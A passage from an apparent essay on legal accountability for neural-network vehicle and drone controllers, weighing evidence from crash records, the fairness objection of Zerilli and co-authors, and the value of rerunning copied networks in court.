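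Less serious crashes are more common, so they provide evidence sooner, and simulation provides it sooner still. But the tests may share the controller's flaw, as happened when NVIDIA used warped video both to train and to test PilotNet.

A good overall safety record also does not settle an individual claim. Aspirin's record cannot show whether it caused one patient's bleeding, and a controller that crashes less often than people do may still have had a defect that caused a fatal crash.

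John Zerilli and three co-authors raise a different objection in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?* (2019). They argue that it would be unfair to demand much more from machines than from people. Courts accept explanations based on what a driver saw, believed and wanted, without examining the driver's brain, even though people often misjudge their own motives. In their view, the same everyday kind of explanation should usually be enough for a machine, for example that it mistook a red truck for a traffic light.

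An everyday explanation can be useful, but it still has to be true. Courts can rely on long experience of how tired, drunk and distracted drivers behave, but they have no such experience with a network that shortens its planned path when its input repeats the word "depicts" over and over. *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022), by Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, defends a higher standard of transparency for algorithms in some situations and discusses automated transport as an area where that standard matters.

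The best reply to the charge of unfairness is that a network can be copied and rerun. An engineer with the right files can give it the same frames a thousand times and change one thing on each run, whereas nobody can put McGee back in the car, leave the phone in its holder and see whether he stops. Asking for such tests applies the ordinary rule that a court should have the best evidence reasonably available, which is much better for a machine than for a person. This is a stronger argument for access to the controller than for interpretability, because an expert can run many of these tests without understanding the network's activations.

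If a drone injures a boy running across a garden because its network failed to respond to him, every drone with the same weights may fail in the same way that afternoon, whereas a driver who looks down at a phone makes a mistake that affects one car. The boy's family may be able to win compensation without knowing why the network failed, but the company needs to know enough of the reason to decide which flights to stop.
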